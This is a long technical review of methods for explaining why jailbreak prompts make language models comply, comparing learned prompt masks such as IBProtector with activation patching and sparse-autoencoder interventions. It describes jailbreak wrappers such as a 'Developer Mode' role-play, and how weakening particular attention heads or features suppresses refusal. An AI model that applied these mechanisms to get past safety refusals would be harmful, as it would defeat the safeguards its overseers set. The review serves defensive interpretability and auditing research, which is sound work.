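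Joint training can produce a mask that encodes the verdict because a single loss adjusts both the mask and the classifier. The loss falls whenever the classifier gets the label right, whether the information comes from the kept tokens or from their positions. A 100-token prompt has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, and only two are needed to encode a verdict of "attack" or "harmless". Jethani and colleagues prove that, under a penalty on the number of kept features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per example if the input fully determines the label and there are no more labels than input features. Researchers add this penalty to get concise explanations, but it also favors masks that encode the label.

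Jointly trained masks can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a hospital predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the most useful input when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. The extractor can keep the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the classifier can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The mask then never includes troponin, although troponin matters for every patient.

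This may be the most worrying kind of leakage for jailbreaks, because a wrapper often has a similar role. The instruction to reply with the librarian's next line contains nothing forbidden, but it changes how the assistant treats the question about the murderer. A leaky mask could leave out that instruction.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier called EVAL-X. During its training, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, and EVAL-X learns to maximise

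E[log q(y | m(x, r))], with each rⱼ equal to 1 or 0 with probability 0.5,

where m(x, r) is the input x under the random mask r, and q is the probability that EVAL-X gives to the true label y. Random masks carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn and must rely on the kept values. The researchers then give it the inputs that the extractor has masked. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the original classifier relied on positions.

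REAL-X builds the same idea into the explanation method. Its classifier learns only from random masks, while its extractor learns to choose masks that help that classifier. The classifier therefore never adapts to the extractor's habits. These are the results on the digits:

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
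| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. BASE-X is a useful control because Jethani and colleagues built it to match REAL-X in everything except the separate training. The two differ by 30 points under EVAL-X, which is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's selections on chest X-rays far above the others, though their rankings mainly measure how plausible the selections look.

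A fall in accuracy under EVAL-X doesn't prove that the mask encodes the verdict. EVAL-X has to make predictions from any subset of the input, which is harder than the original task, so a weak evaluator would also be inaccurate on masks that don't encode the verdict.

Retraining a classifier on the extractor's own masked inputs, as Hooker and colleagues do in ROAR, makes those inputs familiar but can hide leakage, because the new classifier can also learn how the mask encodes the verdict. *Don't be fooled* (2023) gives the same warning about retrained evaluators. Training on random masks, which Hase and colleagues also recommend, deals with both problems.

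### A definition of label leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the problem formally. An extractor has no label leakage if, for every possible input and mask,

p(y | kept values) = p(y | kept values, and the extractor chose this mask).

In the "Please" example, the left side is 0.5 for an attack, because the word is equally common in attacks and harmless prompts. The right side is 1, because the extractor keeps "Please" only in attacks. Feature leakage is defined the same way, with the dropped values in place of the label y.

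Leakage is harder to notice when the kept values really do matter. In another example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, the label is the sum of two independent values, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| First value | Second value | What the extractor keeps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The first value, 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | The second value, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The second value, 0 | 1 |
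| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A classifier that knows this scheme always predicts the right label, even though the extractor hides five of the eight values. Without the scheme, the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2 when the first value is 1. Every kept value contributes to the sum, so a reader of these masks would have no reason to be suspicious.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that an extractor is free of leakage only if the probability of each mask depends solely on the values the mask keeps. They say that REAL-X helps but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Their own method, SUWR, uncovers the input in steps, basing each choice only on what it has already uncovered, and it can't cover anything up again.

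This standard is very strict for a prompt filter. An extractor that removes every "um" and nothing else fails it, because the mask reveals that each missing word was "um", even though that leak is harmless. An auditor should therefore measure how much a mask reveals about the verdict and whether that information affects the target model.

### Random draws in place of a fixed blank

Replacing omitted inputs with a fixed value makes it easy for the extractor to send the classifier a code. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, illustrate this with a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cool weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If the extractor drops the temperature only on warm days, and the system always replaces it with zero, the classifier learns that zero means "warm". The temperature then looks unimportant on every warm day. Ellinson and colleagues call such an input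 a switch feature and prove that a jointly trained system can omit it, without losing accuracy, at least as often as its most common setting occurs.

Their method replaces dropped values with random draws from the data:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the original value of feature j, mⱼ its mask score between 0 and 1, and x̂ⱼ a value drawn at random from those the feature takes elsewhere. A replaced temperature looks like any other temperature, so the classifier can't easily tell that anything is missing.

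Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 features. In three of the tasks, the sign of the eleventh feature determined which of the others produced the label. Each sign was equally likely, so the theory predicts that a leaky method could miss the eleventh feature half the time. INVASE found it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X had median rates of 100%. INVASE's rate closely matches the prediction, which is strong evidence that the theory describes what happened.

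Random draws therefore prevented leakage as well as REAL-X did, and a run took 5 seconds instead of 76. The results were worse on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where 28% to 39% of the features that Hide&Seek marked in the three switch tasks were irrelevant.

The guarantee against leakage holds only if each replacement fits the values that remain. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues draw each value independently, and leakage didn't return even when the features were highly correlated. But none of the experiments used text, where leakage may be more likely. An independently drawn age looks ordinary in a table, but independently drawn words turn a sentence into gibberish, which a classifier could recognise as easily as a row of zeros.

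### IBProtector's fixed target model

Liu and colleagues don't change the target model, Vicuna, while they train IBProtector's extractor. This prevents one kind of leakage, because Vicuna can't learn that a kept "Please" means "attack". But an extractor can still exploit Vicuna's existing tendencies, such as refusing prompts that look damaged. It would only have to detect attacks and damage them more than it damages harmless questions.

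The attacks in the training data are easy to recognize because they look very different from the harmless quiz questions. Both PAIR attacks that Liu and colleagues print begin by assigning a role, and the GCG attacks begin with a command, while a quiz question usually begins with a word like "What" or "Which". The extractor could therefore use the first few words to decide to drop more of what follows. This would fit the case where the filter damaged a content creator's harmless request so badly that LLaMA-2 called it unclear, though one example can't establish the explanation.

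Liu and colleagues write that adding the divergence (KL) term to IBProtector's loss avoids signalling through the mask, because the loss is then a general measure of how well the masked prompt predicts the expected response.

The term does discourage heavy damage. Suppose that a reply can open in only two ways, with a refusal or an acceptance, and that the original attack gives the refusal a probability of 0.1. The loss for that opening depends on what the mask does to this probability:

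| Probability of refusal after masking | Loss from the expected response | Divergence from the original | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

In this simplified case, training favours a mask that makes refusal and acceptance about equally likely over one that makes refusal nearly certain. For quiz questions, the term penalises any damage that changes the answer.

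But every number in the table depends only on the target model's predictions. A mask that removes the role-play and one that scatters full stops throughout the prompt get the same loss if they make refusal equally likely. So although the divergence term limits how much the extractor can gain by damaging attacks, it doesn't distinguish that strategy from finding what drives compliance. Liu and colleagues varied three other settings of the loss but didn't report results without this term, so its effect on leakage is unknown.

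### Better scores for the same explanations

Leakage can also enter through the model that an auditor tests. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put an outer program around a classifier of film reviews. The program contains a detector that recognises three kinds of input, and it responds to each differently:

- It passes a complete review to the original classifier.
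- If it receives only the marked words, it reports full confidence in the original label.
- If it receives a review without the marked words, it reports no confidence in that label.

On complete reviews, the predictions and explanations stay the same. The scores for comprehensiveness change dramatically:

| Source of the marked words | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency gap before | Sufficiency gap after |
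|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in their paper. In the table, their figures are converted back to the sufficiency gap, where lower is better. The gap had little room to shrink because the classifier was already highly confident when given only the marked words.

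With the outer program, random words score 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for the best honest method. The paper reports the same figures for random words on another dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The conclusion would still hold, because 0.65 is higher than every honest score on either dataset.

EVAL-X can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and marked the review words most typical of that label in the training data. With ten marked words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. With 100 marked words, their accuracies were nearly equal.

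Words typical of negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative, so calling them a code is slightly unfair. But marking them doesn't show which words the classifier used. A safety filter could likewise mark the words most typical of attacks and do well under EVAL-X.

A developer can unintentionally inflate the scores by adding masked attacks, paired with refusals, to the target model's safety training. The model may then learn to refuse any prompt that contains many full stops, so almost any mask would appear to remove what made the model comply. Testing random masks would reveal this, because they would score well too. It might not reveal that a model had learned to react only to one filter's masks.

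IBProtector has a milder form of the same problem, because counting refusals after replacing the dropped tokens with full stops mostly repeats its training. An auditor should choose new prompts and replacement methods after the developer has finished training both the filter and the target model. Fluent rewrites are especially useful because they contain few signs of editing that a detector could recognise.

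### Five tests for leakage in a safety mask

These tests are proposals for an auditor; Liu and colleagues ran none of them on IBProtector. The easiest test requires only the extractor's scores. The auditor changes a part of the wrapper that the mask drops and checks whether the scores of the unchanged request change. In the book-club prompt, "staging a play" could become "reading a biography". If the scores of "Who is the murderer in the novel?" change a lot, the mask over the question depends on text outside the question, which counts as leakage under the strict definition. For an extractor that processes text from left to right, the change has to come before the request.

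Another test is to predict the verdict from mask positions alone. The auditor collects masks for attacks and harmless prompts, discards the words, and trains a small classifier on the rows of ones and zeros. The prompts need matching lengths and layouts, with harmless role-plays among them, or the classifier will learn that attacks are longer. Repeating the test on attacks only would show whether the positions predict which ones the target model answered. If the positions predict whether a prompt is an attack but not whether the model answered it, the mask probably encodes a judgement about the text.

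A mask that simply drops a long wrapper will also have a recognisable shape, so being able to predict the verdict from the shape isn't enough to show a problem. The auditor also has to test whether the shape affects the target model, by moving masks between prompts. Suppose the model refuses harmless prompts 40% of the time under masks from attacks, but only 5% of the time under masks from other harmless prompts. If both sets of masks have the same number and lengths of gaps, the gaps' positions are contributing to the refusals even though the attack's words are absent.

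Following the logic of Hide&Seek, an auditor could have a language model fill the dropped positions with natural text that fits the kept tokens, so that the target model can't detect where the gaps were. If the target model still refuses, the kept tokens are probably responsible, but if it no longer refuses, the full stops may have caused the refusals. The auditor has to read the filled prompts, however, because the language model may reconstruct the role-play that made the target model comply.

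The auditor can also retrain the extractor with shuffled labels, pairing each training prompt with a refusal or an answer at random. A precedent outside jailbreak research is 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Jethani and colleagues, in which explanations looked acceptable even for models trained on random labels. If masks from the shuffled extractor block new attacks about as well as the originals, the blocking doesn't depend on anything the extractor learned about attacks. A less drastic test keeps the labels correct but adds many harmless role-plays paired with answers. If the mask over the book-club prompt then changes completely, the original mask probably reflected the prompt's style.

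### Hindsight bias in masks for a single prompt

Some methods have no extractor and search for the best mask for each prompt separately. A typical search removes as many tokens as it can without changing the output. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) explains that this creates hindsight bias. The model may have used a token when it processed the full input, even if it can produce the same output without that token.

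A small model trained to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have been counting both. But an exact search for the smallest sufficient mask always kept a single digit, such as one 8. The answer for that 8 alone is still "more 8s", so the mask is sufficient, but it doesn't indicate that the model counts.

A search over the book-club prompt could fail in the same way. It might end with the fragment "librarian murderer line" if the assistant happens to answer that with the murderer's name. That fragment would be a new jailbreak prompt, and it might not work for the same reason as the original.

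De Cao and colleagues' alternative, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict the mask from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token at each layer. Over many examples, the classifiers learn to keep as few tokens as possible while keeping the output within a set distance of the original. They can drop a token only if the hidden states so far indicate that it is unnecessary. In the digit task, a mask based on the embeddings keeps every digit, because the model hasn't yet combined the digits with the question. A mask based on the next layer keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops the rest.

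The researchers knew which hidden states mattered in this task, so they could measure each method's error, which was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for the exact search. The masks showed that a 24-layer model answering questions about a text needed 13 to 16 layers before it could discard the name of an irrelevant hotel.

DiffMask has an advantage over IBProtector as an explanation, because IBProtector's extractor never receives the target model's hidden states and so can't use what the model has computed. But access to those states brings back the risk of leakage. The later layers of a chat model may already encode whether it will comply or refuse, and a mask predicted from them could encode that too. An auditor who uses such a method on jailbreaks should compare the masks from early and late layers and run the same leakage tests on both.

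## Comparing the mask with interventions inside the model

Editing a prompt can show that some of its words affect compliance, but not how. If replacing the marked tokens makes the model refuse, this removal test doesn't show whether the replacement undid the jailbreak prompt's effect or caused the refusal in some other way. Someone with access to the model's weights can also change the calculations between the prompt and the reply, which helps answer that question.

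### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, as *For What Reason?* (2026) describes it, a researcher runs a model on one prompt and saves its activations, the hidden states at each layer and token position. The researcher then runs the same model on another prompt and replaces the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. The rest of the run proceeds normally, so any change in the output is an effect of the patch.

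For a jailbreak, the two prompts are the plain request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak prompt, which it answers. The direction of copying determines what the test can show. If copying an activation from the refused run makes the model refuse the jailbreak prompt, the attack depended on changing that activation. If copying an activation from the jailbreak run makes the model answer the plain request, that one change is enough for compliance. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes copying from the jailbreak run into the refused run, one attention head at a time, but interprets a large effect as a return towards refusal, which only copying in the opposite direction could show. An auditor should therefore check which run received the copied activation.

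An activation contains thousands of numbers, and copying all of them changes many things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows smaller changes. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here x is the activation, f is a long list of strengths, most of which are zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned numbers, and φ is a nonlinear function. Each row of W_d is a direction. Researchers call these directions features or concepts because many of them respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as requests for computer code.

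A researcher can then patch along a single direction v, scaled to length 1, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h̃ = h_j − (v · h_j)v + (v · h_o)v,

where h_j is the activation from the jailbreak prompt and h_o the one from the original, plain request. If v is (1, 0), h_j is (0.3, 2.0) and h_o is (1.8, 5.0), the patched activation is (1.8, 2.0). Only the first number has changed.

### How LOCA chooses its patches

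Kumar and Ahuja combined these tools in a method called LOCA, for "local, causal". It takes one successful jailbreak at a time and looks for a small set of patches that brings back the refusal:

1. It runs the model on both prompts and records the probabilities of the first token of the reply, p_o for the plain request and p_j for the jailbreak prompt.
2. It matches every token of the jailbreak prompt to one in the plain request. If the jailbreak prompt is longer, LOCA repeats the plain request's tokens until the lengths agree. The template tokens after the user's text are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
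3. It estimates how much each possible patch would reduce the divergence between p_o and p_j.
4. It applies the patch with the best estimate, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

LOCA has to rely on estimates because there are so many possible patches. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, a prompt of about 670 tokens and an SAE with at least 125,000 directions give more than 80 million. The estimate for token i and direction v is

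d(i, v) = [∇KL(p_o ‖ p_j) · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v],

where h_j is the jailbreak activation at token i, h_o the activation of the matched token, and ∇ the gradient with respect to h_j. The first bracket is a slope, meaning how quickly the divergence changes as the activation moves along v. The second is how far the patch would move it. With a slope of −0.5 and a distance of 1.5, the divergence should fall by about 0.75 nats.

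This is a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the slope stays constant. Kumar and Ahuja compared the estimates with the real effects of 28,000 patches on Llama and found a correlation of 0.81. The largest errors were at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested, and most of the model's computation happens after that layer.

### Six to eight patches

Kumar and Ahuja started with 10,800 attack prompts from 35 jailbreak methods and set aside a fifth for testing. From these they kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak prompt, according to the HarmBench judge.

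| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | By layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438, of which they ran 140 | From layer 36 | 9 |

(A caption to the main comparison gives 50 requests, so some averages may come from fewer pairs.)

Six to eight patches are very few compared with earlier work, which restored refusal by changing the activation at every token of the prompt. That could be 50 to 200 positions. Kumar and Ahuja also compared LOCA with two SAE methods, one by Lee and colleagues and the other from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Both SAE methods usually failed to restore refusal after 20 patches.

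That comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which were designed for steering, where the same direction is added at every token. They average the slopes over all tokens and choose every direction at the start, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to patch individual tokens. A further experiment on Gemma-2 suggests that the averaging and the one-off choice caused the failures. LOCA did worse on every measure when it skipped the recalculation after each patch, and when it both skipped the recalculation and averaged the slopes. Recalculation matters because one patch can change what the next one does.

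The results are limited as an explanation of why a model complied. An output counts as a refusal if its first token matches that of the original refusal, and this test fails for some kinds of jailbreak. The results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen patches, although the failures of the older methods suggest that whether 20 patches restore refusal depends on where they are applied.

Surprisingly, LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the user's tokens at random. They suspect that most tokens of a refused request carry similar safety information, so any of them can supply it. If so, a patch shows that changing a given position can restore refusal, but it doesn't link a word in the jailbreak prompt to a particular word in the request.

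LOCA also searches for the easiest way to restore refusal, which may not reverse how the jailbreak worked. A similar problem arose with De Cao and colleagues' digit counter, where a single 8 was enough to reproduce the answer even though the model had counted all the 8s. Copying only values that occurred in a real refusal makes far-fetched shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Patches and the stories about them

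In one of Kumar and Ahuja's case studies, a prompt tells Llama it is in "Developer Mode" and asks for help obtaining illegal weapons. Two patches at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token that names the assistant, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the user's text. They conclude that the "Developer Mode" wrapper made the request look like a harmless programming task, which fits both patches well.

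At layer 3, it took five patches. The first was on part of the word "fabricating", in an instruction to make up answers when the model doesn't know them. It weakened a feature that responds to generic text with no clear pattern. Kumar and Ahuja take this as evidence that the model treated fabrication as harmless, but the patch doesn't support so strong a claim. The last patch strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions. One would expect the opposite, and they accept that they have probably misinterpreted the feature.

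The effect of each patch is a measurement, but the description of the feature is an interpretation based on texts that activate it, and it can sound plausible without accurately reflecting what the feature does. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of assigning Llama's features to categories of harm. One used the kinds of harmful prompt that activated each feature, and the other used the majority opinion of three people who read its description and top examples. The two agreed in only 13% of cases. An auditor should therefore give much more weight to where a patch works than to the feature's description.

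### A cause in the prompt and its carrier in the model

In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly patched tokens the user had written, both words and punctuation. By layer 15, it had shifted towards the template tokens after the user's text, and almost all of its patches were on punctuation. The two trends overlap because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation. Gemma-2 showed a similar pattern.

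Template tokens have the same wording in every prompt, but their activations can vary because attention heads bring in information from earlier text. The instruction to reply with the librarian's next line could cause the library assistant to name the murderer even if, by the middle layers, the full stop after it and the marker that opens the assistant's turn carry its effect.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) shows that changing a model's activations can make an attack succeed without changing the prompt's wording. The experiment used prompts with garbled strings that had failed as attacks. Copying in the activations at the template tokens from successful attacks made most of these prompts succeed.

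A prompt mask can show which part of the prompt causes compliance, but not which token positions inside the model carry that effect. If a mask marks the librarian instruction and LOCA patches a template token, both results can be correct, because the instruction may act through the activations at that token. Disagreement about position therefore doesn't refute the mask. Agreement in the early layers doesn't confirm it either, because Kumar and Ahuja count the user's tokens without separating the request from the wrapper around it.

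The mask and interventions inside the model are directly comparable only before the first layer, where an activation is just the token's embedding and patching it amounts to replacing the token. From the first layer on, information spreads to later positions. There would be a real conflict with the mask if rewriting the marked part of the wrapper left the model compliant while rewriting an unmarked part made it refuse. Testing for this requires no access to the model's internals.

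### How the wrapper weakens refusal

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, the study of attention heads, does separate the request from the wrapper. Its main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. From about 10,000 attacks, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attack, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

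They first found the refusal direction, the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, and calculated how much each head contributes to it. About 20 heads in each model, called the suppressed heads, responded to harmful requests but became much less active under attack. A slightly smaller group, called the persistent heads, became more active under attack.

The next step was to divide each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. The contribution of token k is

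z_k = A_k × (s_k − μ) / σ,

where A_k is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token, s_k measures how strongly the information from that token points towards refusal, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of this measure on harmless prompts. The contributions add up to the head's total.

| Part of the prompt | Suppressed heads, median | Persistent heads, median |
|---|---|---|
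| Harmful request | Within 0.15 of zero | Within 0.15 of zero |
| Wrapper | About −1.5 | About +1.5 |

The request's tokens had nearly the same effect on both groups, and the wrapper accounted for the difference. Some of this result follows from the method. The researchers chose the suppressed heads because attacks lowered their scores, so some part of the prompt had to be responsible. A head's attention shares also add up to 1, so a long wrapper leaves less for the request and pushes the request's contribution towards zero. The low scores could still have come only from a weaker response to the request, but the wrapper's strongly negative contribution rules that out.

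The division among tokens is still an attribution, because nobody changed the tokens. The researchers did intervene on the heads. They took plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and pushed the output of the suppressed heads away from refusal:

| Heads changed | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
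| All suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Weakening a few of these heads is enough to make the models comply, but the researchers do not claim that real attacks work only this way. To show that an attack depends on weakening these heads, they would have to restore the heads during a successful attack and check whether the model refuses.

These results are evidence against masks that mark only the harmful words as explanations of compliance. Such a mask may correctly mark what the model represents as harmful but omit everything that weakened the refusal.

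### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The paper compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last template token, just before the reply. At the end of the user's text, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, activations for the answered harmful requests instead resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

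To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction for each concept and added it to the model's activations. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore attached a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues give these typical answers:

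| Request | Direction added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Harmful | Refusal | No |

The last row is the most informative. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". Instead, the model answered "No" when asked whether a harmful request could cause harm, presumably because "No" is more like a refusal. The unchanged "No" for a harmless request is weaker evidence, because the model would give that answer whether its judgement was unchanged or it was pushed towards the word "No".

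Jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal in these experiments, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of attack. For those attacks, a mask that highlights alarming words would match the harmfulness signal but would not show what suppressed the refusal signal.

Other attacks don't fit this pattern. In *HARC*, successful PAIR attacks on Llama-3.1-8B pushed the harmfulness signal to the harmless side while the refusal signal was active. PAIR rewrites the request itself, so the new wording may hide the harm and leave few alarming words for a mask to mark. The model complied even though its refusal signal was active, so these signals may not reliably predict its behavior. The harmfulness signal returned after the model began writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it.

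Chang and colleagues give a different reason for caution. They calculated a harm direction in 75 small models at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had. In 71 of the models, the identity of that token explained where prompts fell along the direction. Part of an apparent harmfulness signal can therefore reflect how the text ends, for example with a full stop or a question mark. After the researchers subtracted the average for each final token, models pretrained on the same data still mostly agreed, with a corrected correlation of 0.74 for most of the data mixes, which suggests that some signal remained.

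### Why internal attributions need testing too

Findings from inside the model can be wrong, because researchers have to choose which heads, features or weights to examine and can choose the wrong ones. Disagreement with such a finding is therefore not enough to show that a mask is wrong.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) mapped how features influence each other in Llama-2-7B and compared each attack's map with the map for a harmless prompt. Four of their 30 attacks succeeded. For each of these, they zeroed the three features that had emerged most strongly under attack, but this never restored refusal.

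Wagle and colleagues conclude that attacks spread their effects over many features, but they may have tested the wrong features. For one attack, they found only three features, so the test removed all of them. The choice of contrast may have caused this, because a harmless prompt differs from an attack in both its request and its wrapper. It is also doubtful that some of the attacks succeeded, since in one reply the model opens by describing itself as a responsible and ethical AI. These four cases are too weak to show that attacks spread their effects over many features, but they do show that a feature's high rank in an attribution graph doesn't guarantee an effect.

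Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, where they audited methods for ranking a model's weights by importance. They ranked rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the 30% of rows each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

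| Ranking method | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Ranking rows by mean activation gave almost the same order every time, but removing the lowest-ranked rows broke the model. Similarly, an auditor shouldn't trust a prompt mask just because it stays the same when the extractor is retrained.

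Eswar and colleagues then tried to make models refuse more by using the rankings to remove rows that promote compliance. Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients or relevance propagation raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Removing the rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. Removing random rows from the same layers had far less effect than removing those chosen by relevance propagation.

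However, the two successful methods chose almost entirely different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1% were shared by both. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that each set is sufficient, not that it is necessary or unique. There may be no single correct internal explanation for a prompt mask to match.

Prakash and colleagues found that redundancy can also hide parts of the mechanism. They searched for SAE features whose removal makes a model comply with plain harmful requests, and found 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts tested. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing, but Llama answered about 600 of 861 prompts with the whole set removed and only 372 with the inactive features left in place. The inactive features had evidently switched on as backups once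 the others were removed.

An auditor who removes one feature and sees no effect can't conclude that the feature was irrelevant, because a dormant feature may have taken over. But some of these backup features may be products of the experiment. In Llama, about 72% of them became active at the marker that opens every text. The model processes that marker before anything the user wrote, so the activity there can't depend on the request and must come from removing the other features.

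### Checking a mask against the model

These findings suggest a check that doesn't require the mask and the internal evidence to agree about position. It asks whether the marked text has its effect through the places that carry the jailbreak's effect:

1. Collect jailbreak prompts that the target model answers although it refuses the plain requests, and judge the whole replies.
2. Search for the carriers without looking at the mask. These are places in the early or middle layers where activations from the refused run restore refusal. LOCA is one way to find them.
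3. Rewrite the marked part of the wrapper fluently, with the same number of tokens, and leave the request unchanged. For a filter like IBProtector, the part to rewrite is what the filter drops.
4. If the model now refuses, run the rewritten prompt again and copy in the original jailbreak's activations at the carriers. Equal lengths mean that the positions line up, so there is no need to match tokens artificially.

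| After the rewrite | After copying the activations back | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | It complies again | The marked text drives compliance through these carriers |
| The model refuses | It still refuses | The effect takes another route, or the search missed some carriers |
| The model complies | Not applicable | The marked text isn't necessary, perhaps because another part of the wrapper is enough |

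The test is informative only if the layer is early enough. In the final layers, the activation at the last template token contains most of the decision about how to begin the reply, so copying it would restore compliance whichever words the mask had marked.

The auditor should repeat the test with random masks of the same size and with the same number of random positions. If random masks give the same result, the result doesn't depend on which words the learned mask selected. The auditor should also test the patches from step 2 on the same wrappers with harmless requests, because an intervention can restore refusal by making the model refuse everything. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives an example of this problem, using attacks that write the opening of the model's reply. Adding a harmfulness direction at every position restored refusal for 58% of harmful prompts, but the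 model also refused 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only at the positions of the reply restored refusal for 48% of harmful prompts, and the model refused 12% of harmless ones.

No published study appears to have compared a learned prompt mask with interventions inside the model. IBProtector would be a feasible place to start because both models it was trained to protect have public weights. The closest work, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), studies how a suggestion in the prompt influences a model's answer, not jailbreaks. It patched activations at the tokens with the highest attribution scores and, for comparison, at random tokens. Patching the high-scoring tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as patching random ones, but even the largest set of high-scoring tokens recovered only 16% of the effect in a Gemma model and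 19% in a DeepSeek model.
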